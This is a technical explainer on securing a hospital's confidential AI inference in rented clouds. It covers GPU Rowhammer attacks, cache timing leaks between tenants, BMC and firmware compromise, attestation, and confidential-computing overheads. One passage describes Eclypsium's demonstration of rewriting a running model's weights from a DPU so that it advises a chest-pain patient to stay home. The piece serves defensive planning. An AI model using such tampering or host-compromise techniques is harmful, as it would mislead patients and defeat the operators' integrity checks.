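They then enabled ECC on an A6000. ECC detected a double flip about once an hour on average, and each one stopped the GPU until a reset. They estimate one every 20 minutes for the more vulnerable A5000. Recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so in the worst case an attacker could keep an A5000 out of service about half the time. The damage can also remain after the attacker leaves, because the GPU permanently retires a row after each of these errors and reports itself as defective after nine in one bank. The team reached that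 state within 18 hours.

ECC didn't protect the host either. A triple flip went undetected, and the researchers used one to gain root through the driver weakness from *GPUBreach* with the IOMMU on. Double flips also worked, but only with the IOMMU off. The GPU detects them but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and the rest of the attack takes less than 1 millisecond. Finding usable flips on the card took about four days, and the final stage took under two minutes.

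The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gives root access on all four cards with ECC enabled. The paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three were rented from a provider that didn't offer ECC.

OSG (2026), a research-computing network, summarises the guidance NVIDIA issued in response, which is to use ECC together with the IOMMU, choose data-centre cards where security matters most, monitor memory errors, and review who shares each GPU. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. The triple-flip result means that "block" is not true in general, but "substantially limit" seems fair, because on the A6000 the researchers found 26 usable double flips and only one usable triple flip. Monitoring also helps, although Lin and colleagues found that the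 counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

### Which memory was affected

All the bit flips in these three papers were on workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which use GDDR6 memory. Most large data-centre GPUs use HBM, a type of memory with stacked chips.

| Memory | Cards with flips | Cards tested without flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080, newer "Ada" workstation cards |
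| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

A test that produces no bit flips is weak evidence of safety. In 2025 the A6000 showed about two flips per bank, and a year later a better attack on the same model of card produced more than 14,000. The A100 result comes from the earlier, weaker attack. The A100's memory also has error correction built into the chips, which can hide single flips. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA has said in a notice that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, whose data-centre models use newer kinds of HBM. HBM is still the better choice on present evidence, since nobody in these papers flipped a bit in it.

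### Timing leaks inside a shared inference server

Tenants can also share the program that runs the model. The supplier might serve ten hospitals from one copy of its model, because a second copy would double the number of GPUs needed. All ten hospitals' requests would then run inside the same virtual machine, and no barrier described so far would separate them, even if the virtual machine were confidential.

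The leak comes from reusing stored results. Before answering, a language model computes intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt and stores them in the key-value cache. In most language models, these results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that open with the same text have the same results for that opening. The server can reuse them, which lets the second answer start sooner. A tenant who notices an unusually fast response learns that somebody recently sent the same opening. If the opening contained a patient's name and diagnosis, a fast response would confirm the tenant's guess about that patient.

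According to Zhou and colleagues, one tenant's requests can also affect another's response times when a server processes several tenants' requests in one batch or reuses stored results for prompts with similar meanings. They cite attacks that infer the contents of encrypted responses from network packet sizes. Separate caches would not prevent these attacks.

The simplest remedy for the timing leak is a separate cache for each tenant, and its main cost is memory. Take an illustrative model with 80 layers, each of which stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token, at two bytes per number. One token then takes

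2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about a third of a megabyte. If every request begins with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions from the supplier, one shared copy of the results takes about 0.66 GB and ten separate copies take 6.6 GB. The difference would hold 18,000 more tokens of doctors' conversations. The extra computing is small for a busy hospital, which has to process the instructions again only when they have dropped out of its cache.

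The supplier can avoid most of this loss by sharing only the results for its standard instructions, which reveal nothing about patients, and keeping the results for everything after them separate for each hospital. Different hospitals' records rarely begin with the same text, so separating them sacrifices little reuse.

The same leak exists between doctors in one hospital. Someone with a stolen account could test guesses about patients whose records that doctor may not open, which would contradict the matrix, where the damage stops at the doctor's own permissions. A separate cache for each doctor would fix this, but colleagues who treat the same patient would then wait while the model processed the same record again. Separating the cache by patient is better. The hospital's application already checks whether a doctor may open a record, so it can attach a patient label to each request, and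 the server can reuse results only between requests with the same label. Timing would then reveal only that a colleague had asked about a patient whose record the doctor may already read.

### The choice for the hospital

The hospital should rent a dedicated server at each site and run the supplier's confidential VM there with whole GPUs. Partitioning a GPU isn't really an alternative, because NVIDIA's confidential computing, as *GPUHammer* describes it, assigns one or more entire GPUs to a single confidential VM. A large model probably needs most of the server's GPUs anyway, so keeping other customers off the rest adds little cost. If the model needed only one GPU out of eight, a dedicated server could cost up to eight times as much, and a confidential VM with one whole GPU on a shared host would be the sensible compromise.

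The contract should specify data-centre GPUs with HBM and require ECC and the IOMMU to be on. It should also give the hospital each card's memory-error history and the right to a replacement if errors rise sharply, since an earlier tenant may have worn the card out. Inside the confidential VM, the supplier can use containers to organise its own programs, as long as nobody counts them as a barrier in the matrix. The model server should keep a separate cache for each patient.

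A dedicated server protects a tenant from other current tenants, but not from those who used it before. A former tenant who gained root on the host may have altered its firmware, and reinstalling the operating system would not remove the change.

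## Checking firmware and management controllers before trusting a server

Firmware survives a reinstalled operating system because it sits in memory chips on the motherboard and on the devices attached to it, not on the disks. A GPU server has three main kinds:

- Boot firmware, called UEFI on modern servers and BIOS on older ones, runs first when the machine starts. It prepares the memory and devices, then loads the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system's kernel.
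- Device firmware runs on the processors inside GPUs, disks and network cards. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with a whole computer on it, and it can often read and write the server's main memory directly.
- The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the motherboard, with its own firmware and network connection. Administrators use it to restart a server, change its start-up settings or replace its firmware from a distance, even when the server is switched off.

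An attacker who controls boot firmware can corrupt the kernel before it starts, so the defences have to begin earlier.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot stops unapproved software from running. The boot firmware holds a list of trusted public keys and checks the signature on the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader then checks the kernel the same way. If a signature is missing or wrong, the file doesn't run.

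Measured boot stops nothing, but it keeps a record. Before each stage starts the next, it computes a hash of the next stage's code and sends this measurement to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. The TPM keeps the record in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only add a measurement, and the TPM then computes

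PCR_new = Hash(PCR_old || measurement),

where || means joining two values end to end. The boot registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy one that multiplies the old value by 10, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 0. A real server spreads the record over several registers.

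| Stage | What measures it | Approved measurement | PCR afterwards | PCR if the bootloader's measurement is 46 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boot firmware | A small start-up block | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bootloader | Boot firmware | 45 | 68 | 69 |
| Kernel | Bootloader | 8 | 9 | 19 |

The approved machine's register ends at 9 and the altered one's at 19. The altered bootloader can't remove its own measurement, because the boot firmware sent that measurement before the bootloader ran. The bootloader could still send a false measurement for the kernel. With the toy hash, a false value of 95 would bring the register back to 9, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a value for a real hash such as SHA-256.

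*What does Remote Attestation buy you*, from the Linux Plumbers Conference, traces the chain of measurements back from the operating system to the bootloader, the firmware and the start-up block. On some Intel machines, a separate processor also measures the start-up block. If an attacker replaces the first code that does any measuring, every later value in the record may be false.

The two methods work better together. Register PCR 7 records whether secure boot was on and which keys the machine trusted, so a remote verifier can detect that somebody has switched secure boot off.

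A correct PCR value identifies the code that started but doesn't show that the code is safe. Binarly (2026), a firmware security company, describes a flaw called LogoFAIL in the part of UEFI firmware that reads image files during start-up. An attacker who controls the operating system saves a malformed image to the disk and restarts the machine, and the firmware runs the attacker's code while trying to read the image. The firmware is still the maker's own, with a valid signature and the expected hash.

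### The reference-value gap

A verifier also needs to know which PCR values to expect. TPMs are in almost every business laptop and server, but *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that no public database of known-good TPM measurements has ever existed.

Checking measurements is hard partly because a machine can have many correct values. A new firmware version, a changed setting or a different order of events gives a different result. Dasharo, which makes boot firmware, notes that some measurements also depend on what the user does during start-up. A provider with five server models, four firmware versions of each and three approved configurations might need 60 reference values for a single register, and more after every update.

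A mismatch is also hard to investigate. The server keeps a log of its measurements, and a verifier can repeat the calculation from the log to see whether it gives the PCR value that the TPM signed. If it doesn't, at least one entry is false. *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log*, a blog post by mjg59, explains that the verifier can't tell which one, so it can't trust any of the entries for that register. Even an accurate log may not help much. According to Dasharo, the log's format rarely gives enough information to understand what the firmware measured.

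A customer who rents a server may be unable to check its earliest boot stages. In AWS's TPM service, NitroTPM, the first two registers cover early boot code that Amazon controls. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that these registers always hold constant values so that the company can update the code safely. Customers therefore can't use them to detect a change in that code, whether Amazon or an intruder made it.

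Some makers do publish values. According to its *TPM Reference Measurements*, NVIDIA issues them with each software and firmware release of a system, but only for registers that don't vary between machines. For everything else, an operator can record a baseline when a server arrives. The baseline will reveal later changes, but an implant that was already there becomes part of it. Comparing several servers of the same model from different dealers reduces this risk, because an attacker would have to alter all of them in the same way.

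### What an attacker can do from the management controller

The host's PCRs generally don't cover the BMC, because a different processor runs its firmware. This omission is serious because the BMC can change what the host starts.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package that many data centres use. The company's security researchers found them from a device's firmware image, without source code, and wrote nine working exploits.

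The BMC's response time revealed how many characters of a submitted username were right, because the BMC stopped checking at the first wrong one. With a valid username, the team could obtain a hash of the password through a weakness that has been public since 2013, then guess the password on their own computers. They also ran their own code on the BMC without a password, because the login code copied whatever it received into a fixed-size space without checking the length. The firmware lacked the usual defences against these bugs, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses.

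The team then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the host's bootloader settings and get a command line on its operating system without any credentials. Secure boot was off on that machine, but the team also confirmed that they could switch it off by using the BMC to write directly to the chip that stores the host's firmware settings. Secure boot on the host is therefore not an independent barrier against someone who controls this BMC.

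The firmware came from American Megatrends (AMI), which has patched the flaws NVIDIA reported. NVIDIA studied only one package, but other makers have similar problems. In August 2026, the network-scanning company runZero listed eight affected BMC families, including those from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Fujitsu. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that runZero's scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, 54% with at least one of the new flaws. The scan of internal networks, which is more relevant to a cloud provider, found a critical vulnerability in 29% of more than 120,000 BMCs.

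Many of the new flaws require a login first, but that offers little protection. *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a separate scan in which two-thirds of 36,872 exposed BMCs gave out password hashes through the same 2013 weakness that NVIDIA's team used. Criminals and spies also attack BMCs. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* (Goodin, 2025) reports a June 2025 CISA warning that hackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI's firmware with the maximum severity rating of 10.

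### Changing a model's answers from below

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, used an NVIDIA computing platform to demonstrate that an attacker with such access could remotely alter the weights of a running AI model. In one test the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing, according to 何's (2026) Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*.

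In this scenario, the attacker must already have access to the DPU or the BMC, and the relevant protections must be off, according to Kalaycı (2026) in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account of CNN's reporting. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory. The demonstration is therefore evidence of the damage that can follow a compromise, but it provides little evidence of how often one will happen.

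Start-up checks are not enough, because secure boot, measured boot and signature checks on the model file all finish before the attacker changes anything. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the result an "integrity gap" between the trusted file and the state in memory that produces the answers. As with *GPUBreach*, hashing the file on disk again would not detect the change.

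In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) announced the work for Eclypsium and described the compromise as "outside the visibility of traditional security controls". Such controls mostly run in the host's operating system, where they watch programs, files and network connections. A DPU that writes directly to memory doesn't need to start a program or touch a file on the host.

An attacker who already has root on the host doesn't need a DPU. Drawing on the same report, Geller (2026) notes in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the operating system, its kernel and the graphics drivers make the host the easiest target. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) tested a simpler attack for the security company Stealthium, in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory. They found that tools focused on the main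 processor miss this kind of attack. Stealthium's sensor links each program that starts on the GPU to the Python code that launched it. This works for a malicious module but would probably miss a write from a DPU. The company is also researching ways to detect the changed weights.

Kalaycı reports that two independent hardware experts reviewed Eclypsium's findings at CNN's request and considered them credible. NVIDIA responded that strong memory-access protections block this path. These positions are compatible because Eclypsium also accepts that the protections' value depends on how operators configure and use them. For a DPU, the main protection is presumably the IOMMU, which operators may have to enable themselves.

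Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, which is a reason for caution about how urgent the threat is. Its *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* promotes its monitoring of hardware and firmware in AI data centres, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for startups. The mechanism is easy to believe, since anything that can write to the memory holding the weights can change the model's answers.

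A small change would be more dangerous for the hospital than a large one. Standard test questions would quickly expose a model that had stopped working, but could easily miss one that gave bad advice only about chest pain.

### Accepting a new or returned server

A server should go through the same routine when it first arrives and each time a tenant returns it:

1. Connect the BMC only to a separate management network, with no route to the internet or to tenants. Give it a new, long, random password.
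2. List the components and firmware versions, confirm that the parts are genuine, and compare the versions with the makers' security notices.
3. Install current signed firmware, starting with the BMC because it can interfere with the rest.
4. Erase the disks and every other store that keeps its contents without power.
5. Switch on secure boot and the IOMMU, and set a password on the UEFI settings.
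6. Restart the server, measure it again and compare the results on another machine. Keep it out of service until somebody has explained every difference.

The password's length matters because an attacker can test guesses against the leaked hashes. An attacker who could try a trillion passwords a second would exhaust all 62⁸ combinations of eight random letters and digits in less than four minutes. Exhausting the combinations for sixteen characters would take about 1.5 billion years.

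The separate network is necessary but not sufficient. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* describes an attack that moves from a compromised host to the management network over PCIe, the server's internal connection between processor and devices, and can then take over the whole fleet. So the provider should also block traffic between BMCs and disable the host's access to its BMC where the maker allows it.

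Version checks catch a more ordinary failure, a missing patch. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes an earlier campaign in which attackers exploited a flaw that HP had patched four years before, on machines where nobody had installed the patch. A NIST guide demonstrates how a buyer can verify that components and firmware are genuine and that nobody has altered them during manufacturing, delivery or use.

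In 2019, Eclypsium discovered Cloudborne, an attack in which a tenant could plant code in a rented server's baseboard management controller (BMC). The code stayed there for the next tenant, even if the disks were wiped. Installing fresh firmware should remove an implant like this, but an infected BMC might report a successful update without performing it. If the operator suspects an implant, a technician should rewrite the chip with external equipment or replace the board.

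The hospital rents its servers, so it can't do any of this itself. Its contract should require the provider to follow the routine and give it the versions and measurements for each machine, though a dishonest provider could falsify them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the records and weights even then, but the routine is still necessary. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires secure boot, an IOMMU and validated firmware on a server that runs confidential VMs.

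## Running a model in confidential computing on CPU and GPU

In confidential computing, the CPU and GPU protect data from the host by encrypting what leaves their packages and blocking the host from reading what stays inside.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose the confidential VM is running at one site, has passed attestation and has loaded the supplier's weights onto the GPUs. A doctor asks whether a new drug is safe to take with a patient's other prescriptions.

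1. The hospital's application adds the relevant part of the record, encrypts the request with a key that it shares only with the confidential VM, and sends it.
2. The cloud provider's network card puts the encrypted packets in memory that the host and the VM share. The VM copies them into its private memory and decrypts them there.
3. The model server inside the VM turns the text into tokens. NVIDIA's driver software, also inside the VM, encrypts them with a session key that it shares with the GPU. It puts the result in a staging buffer, another area of shared memory.
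4. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into protected memory.
5. The GPU processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Each token goes back to the VM through the staging buffer, again encrypted.
6. The VM encrypts the answer for the hospital's application, which decrypts it and shows it to the doctor.

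The provider's network and host software carry the request the whole way without holding it in readable form.

### Keeping the hypervisor out of memory

A normal hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. Under Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, the hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but it can't read what a confidential VM keeps in private memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential VM has its own temporary key. An encryption engine inside the processor uses this key to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back.

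Encryption stops a hypervisor from reading a page of memory, but not from swapping it with another page or restoring an old copy, which would leave the VM working from wrong or outdated data. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records which VM owns each page and where the page belongs. AMD's older SEV has no such table, so *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP. TDX relies instead on the TDX module, a small program signed by Intel that has more privilege than the hypervisor. The TCB includes this module on Intel's chips and the security processor's firmware on AMD's.

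Both technologies also let devices access only the pages that the VM has marked as shared. In Eclypsium's demonstration, an attacker on a DPU rewrote a model in an ordinary server's memory. The same attacker should find only encrypted records and weights in a confidential VM's shared pages.

Intel's older SGX technology protects only an enclave, a selected part of one program, and leaves even the operating system outside the trust boundary. *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes this as the narrowest boundary among the platforms it compares. A confidential VM contains a whole operating system, drivers, libraries and the model server, and a flaw in any of them could expose the records. But the supplier can move existing software into the VM almost unchanged, whereas an enclave usually requires developers to split the program.

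The hospital has to use a confidential VM because NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with one. The supplier can still shrink the TCB by leaving remote login, debugging tools and unused services out of the guest image.

### Protected memory and session keys on the GPU

Gu and colleagues studied the H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. In confidential mode, most of its memory (for example, about 90%) becomes a protected region that the host can't reach. The GPU doesn't encrypt this memory. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processing cores, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the connections.

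A hardware firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, through which a host normally manages the card. The researchers read all 4.2 million register positions from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA doesn't document these registers, so outsiders can't judge whether they reveal anything useful. Confidential mode also restricts the server's management controller, which, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, can see general information about the card's health but can't reach tenants' data.

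The driver and the GPU agree on their keys using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard. Its central step is a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret while an attacker listens. A toy version starts with two public numbers, 23 and 5:

- The driver secretly picks 6. It computes 5⁶, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8.
- The GPU secretly picks 15. It computes 5¹⁵, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 19.
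- The driver computes 19⁶ and the GPU computes 8¹⁵. Dividing by 23 leaves both with the remainder 2, which is their shared secret.

The host sees 23, 5, 8 and 19. With numbers this small it could find the secret by trial and error, but nobody has published a practical way to find it at the sizes used in practice. A hostile host might instead impersonate each side to the other, so the driver must also confirm, as part of attestation, that it is communicating with a genuine GPU.

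The two sides derive 44 keys from the shared secret, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). Different GPU engines use different keys, and traffic to the GPU uses different keys from traffic coming back. Each encrypted message carries a tag that reveals any alteration. The sender and receiver also keep separate counts of the messages and use the count in the encryption, so decryption fails if the host resends an old message.

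### Six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU

The staging buffer is safe only if the driver encrypts everything sensitive before putting it there. To check this, Gu and colleagues added logging to NVIDIA's kernel driver, the only part of the system with public source code, and copied shared memory to see what a hostile host would see. For the closed parts, they consulted NVIDIA's patents and replaced the OpenSSL encryption library with a version that recorded every call. They identified six types of data path.

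| Path | Protection | What the host can still see or change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Encrypted contents | It can read queue positions and message counts, and could change positions to reorder, repeat or skip commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted contents | It can tell large transfers from small ones by their timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents with tags | It can see a pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
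| Unified memory, which moves data between processor and GPU automatically | Signed set-up commands, then encrypted commands | It can read the set-up commands, and read or change their queue positions and completion signals |
| Commands to wipe freed GPU memory | Signed but not encrypted | It can read the commands and change the signals that report completion |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the code is closed | Unknown |

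The command path leaked the most. An attacker first has to find the queue in the VM's large memory. This is quick because the queue's address table begins with the table's own address, so the attacker can scan for pages whose first number matches their location. The attacker can then often infer the type of command from the number of elements in a message.

None of these leaks reveals prompts or weights to the host. The slides for the 2026 conference version conclude that the system ["secures bulk data, but not always the context around it"]. The possible changes to command order are more worrying than the leaks because they affect integrity. The researchers say such changes could partly undermine correct execution, but don't demonstrate one that alters a model's answer.

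CUDA matters most to the hospital, because prompts and weights take that path. The researchers saw CUDA obtain the keys for bulk transfers, but could only infer how it used them. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) later copied 8.25 GiB from a newer GPU and recorded the processor decrypting 8.44 GiB. Bulk data therefore does seem to leave the GPU encrypted. Their test doesn't show how CUDA protects smaller items, such as the parameters of each GPU program.

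Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but the paper records no reply. They recommend encrypting the queue information and hiding the differences in timing. They also found that newer drivers use separate keys for wiping memory, while earlier drivers reused another key. One of the new keys is not yet in use, and the researchers suspect that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the wiping commands. The hospital should ask the provider which of these weaknesses remain in the driver version it will run.

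### Direct encrypted links

Newer hardware can work without the staging buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts all traffic on the PCIe connection between processor and device. A companion standard, TDISP, lets a confidential VM verify a device and then give it access to the VM's private memory. The driver would no longer need to select which items to encrypt, so it would be less likely to leave one exposed.

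The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the new standards. NVIDIA's 2025 white paper presents direct links as an option for Blackwell GPUs. But Gu and colleagues report that the release notes for a later driver, version 590, still list only the staging buffer for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. The software that Asad and Grunseid tested later that year still used staging buffers.

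Direct access also weakens security, because the GPU joins the TCB for the VM's private memory. With a staging buffer, a compromised GPU can see the data the VM sends it and return false results, but it can't read the VM's other memory directly. The buffer doesn't protect the VM completely, since *GPUBreach* showed that false messages can still corrupt a driver. Even so, a hospital that moves to direct links should expect a flaw in GPU firmware to do more damage.

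A large model may need several GPUs, so the links between them matter too. On Hopper, one VM can use all eight GPUs in a server, but the NVLink connections between them carry unencrypted data. Someone who could tap those connections might recover parts of the records or weights. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs, so the hospital should require Blackwell or a newer generation if the model needs more than one GPU. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Rubin architecture as the next generation with confidential computing.

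Spreading a model across several servers is harder. Network cards normally move data straight into GPU memory, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data takes a slower route through the CPUs.

### How much speed it costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran each model with protection on and off on the same server, which had eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX. In the table, "adapted" software includes changes made for confidential mode.

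| Model | GPUs | Requests at once | Conditions | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 16 to 64 | Standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 1 to 32 | Adapted software | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 32 | Adapted software, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 32 | Adapted software, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 64 to 128 | Adapted software, 2,048-token answers | 5.4% |
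| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 32 | Adapted software, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The losses come from communication, starting with the commands that tell the GPU what to do. Submitting one command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without, a difference of about 12.25. When the researchers ran a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, with eight requests at once, the serving program vLLM submitted about 185 commands for each round of tokens. The expected delay per round is

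185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds.

An unprotected round took 4.5 milliseconds. Protection should add 2.3 milliseconds, for a total of 6.8, which matches the measurement. Throughput fell by a third. Serving more requests at once spreads the added delay over more tokens.

Software can also record a sequence of commands and replay it with a single submission. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per round, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

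The second delay occurs when a new token is copied back to the processor. Normally the processor requests the copy and prepares the next round while it waits. In confidential mode, the request blocks the processor until the copy finishes, and the GPU sits idle. The adapted software moves the wait to a separate thread, which accounts for most of the improvement on a single GPU.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs is a third source of overhead, which these software changes can't remove. It reduced the speed of large transfers by 10% to 18% and made short messages take about four times as long. During prefill, the GPUs have to wait while they exchange results for the whole prompt. They exchange much less at a time during decode, so the prefill overhead is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the traffic. With four GPUs instead of eight, MiniMax-M2.7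 kept 94% of its throughput and lost about half as much throughput to encryption.

Other vendors' measurements vary widely. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs, with 4 to 256 requests at once. Yin and Wang (2026), writing for the confidential-computing company Phala, found losses of 13% to 27% on Blackwell. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) of the company Tinfoil found that the time between tokens on B300 GPUs rose by about 1% with adapted software but more than doubled with standard software under light load.

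Differences in serving software probably explain much of this range, so a buyer should ask which software a quoted figure applies to. Phala and Tinfoil sell confidential services and would benefit from low figures, which makes their high ones more credible.

The newer hardware hasn't reduced every overhead. Verma and Drean found that protection made command submission about 2 times slower on Hopper and 3.5 times slower on Blackwell. Training also loses more performance than well-configured serving does. Verma and Drean measured training losses of 18% to 32% across the two generations, while Asad and Grunseid found 10% to 13% on Blackwell at standard 16-bit precision.

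The headline figure of 3% is probably too low for the hospital. Its doctors send long records and want short answers, so prefill makes up much of the work. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 9% and 11% on two large models with 4,000-token prompts and 256-token answers, though with some optimisations off. It would be sensible for the hospital to plan for a loss of 10% to 15%. It would then need 11% to 18% more GPU capacity to serve the same load (1/0.90 to 1/0.85 times as much). It should test this on its own traffic before signing.

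### Computing without trusted hardware

Cryptography can protect records during computation without special hardware. With homomorphic encryption, a server computes on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can decrypt. The supplier could run the model on its own servers without seeing the hospital's records, and the weights would never leave the supplier. This would remove the cloud provider and the chip maker from the TCB for the records' secrecy. It wouldn't by itself prove that the supplier ran the approved model.

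Multi-party computation splits each number into random-looking shares and gives each share to a different organisation. To share the number 70, the hospital might send 91 to one organisation and 79 to another. These add up to 170, and dropping the hundreds gives 70, but neither share reveals anything alone. The organisations can add shared numbers without talking to each other, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a large language model needs billions of multiplications for every token. If the organisations pool their shares, they can recover the original numbers.

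*When Agents Handle Secrets* puts the overhead of both cryptographic methods at two to four orders of magnitude, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. For a doctor who needs an answer within thirty seconds, confidential computing is the only practical choice of the three. The cryptographic methods are better suited to small calculations, such as a risk score based on a few test results.

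### What the operator can still do

The operator still controls the power, the network and CPU scheduling. It can switch the server off, detach a GPU, or give the VM so little processor time that answers arrive too late to be useful. None of these actions exposes the records. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the hypervisor can't reach the encryption keys, and that the keys disappear when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets.

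A deliberate slowdown is harder to prove than an outage, so the hospital should record response times on its own servers and set a maximum response time in the contract. The operator could delay all traffic from one hospital, or all unusually long requests, but it can't pick out one patient's requests because it can't read them.

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* notes that the provider can't trust its tenants' software either. The provider can't inspect a confidential VM for malicious code, so it depends on the hypervisor and the IOMMU to contain any that is there.

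The operator can also see when requests arrive, how large the encrypted packets are, and when the VM and the GPU use the staging buffer. Each round of new tokens passes through that buffer, so the operator could probably estimate the length of an answer when the server is handling only one request. Handling several requests at once would make this harder.

The VM can hide answer lengths on the network by waiting until each answer is complete and padding it to a standard size before sending it. The doctor then can't start reading while the model is still generating the answer, which is tolerable for short answers. Padding doesn't hide activity in the staging buffer from the host. If the VM kept the GPU working for a standard time on every answer, that activity would reveal much less about the answer's length, but this would waste GPU time.

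## Verifying a machine and releasing keys to it

A confidential VM protects the records and weights only if the hardware protection is on and the VM started from the approved guest image. A dishonest operator could instead start an ordinary VM at the same network address, so the supplier and the hospital need evidence of what is running before either sends anything secret.

### The protocol in order

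Suppose a server at the first site has restarted and its confidential VM needs the key to the weights.

1. The VM contacts the key broker, which replies with a nonce, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. Software in the VM creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and passes the result to the processor.
3. The processor signs a report that contains this hash, the measurement of the guest image, the firmware versions and the security settings. This report is the evidence.
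4. A verifier checks that the signature leads back to the processor maker's root key and that the hash includes the right nonce. It then compares the measurement, versions and settings with its reference values.
5. The broker applies its release policy to the verifier's result.
6. If the machine passes, the broker encrypts the key to the weights so that only the VM's private key can decrypt it, and sends it to the VM.

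The nonce prevents the operator from recording good evidence, changing the image, and then presenting the old evidence. The evidence also includes the VM's public key, so anyone else who intercepts the broker's reply can't use it. Neither measure helps against an attacker who has stolen a processor's signing key and can forge the whole report.

### Who should run each part

Attestation has three roles, which *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) outlines for a system that extends attestation to client programs. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier assesses it, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. In the hospital example, the confidential VM is the attester. The relying parties are the key broker, for the weights, and the hospital's application, for the records.

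The cloud provider has to host the attester, so it should not also run the verifier. If it did, it could report success for any machine. The independent company that runs the key broker should run the verifier for the weights, and the hospital should run its own for the records. The supplier is a poor choice to run the hospital's verifier because it wrote the guest image.

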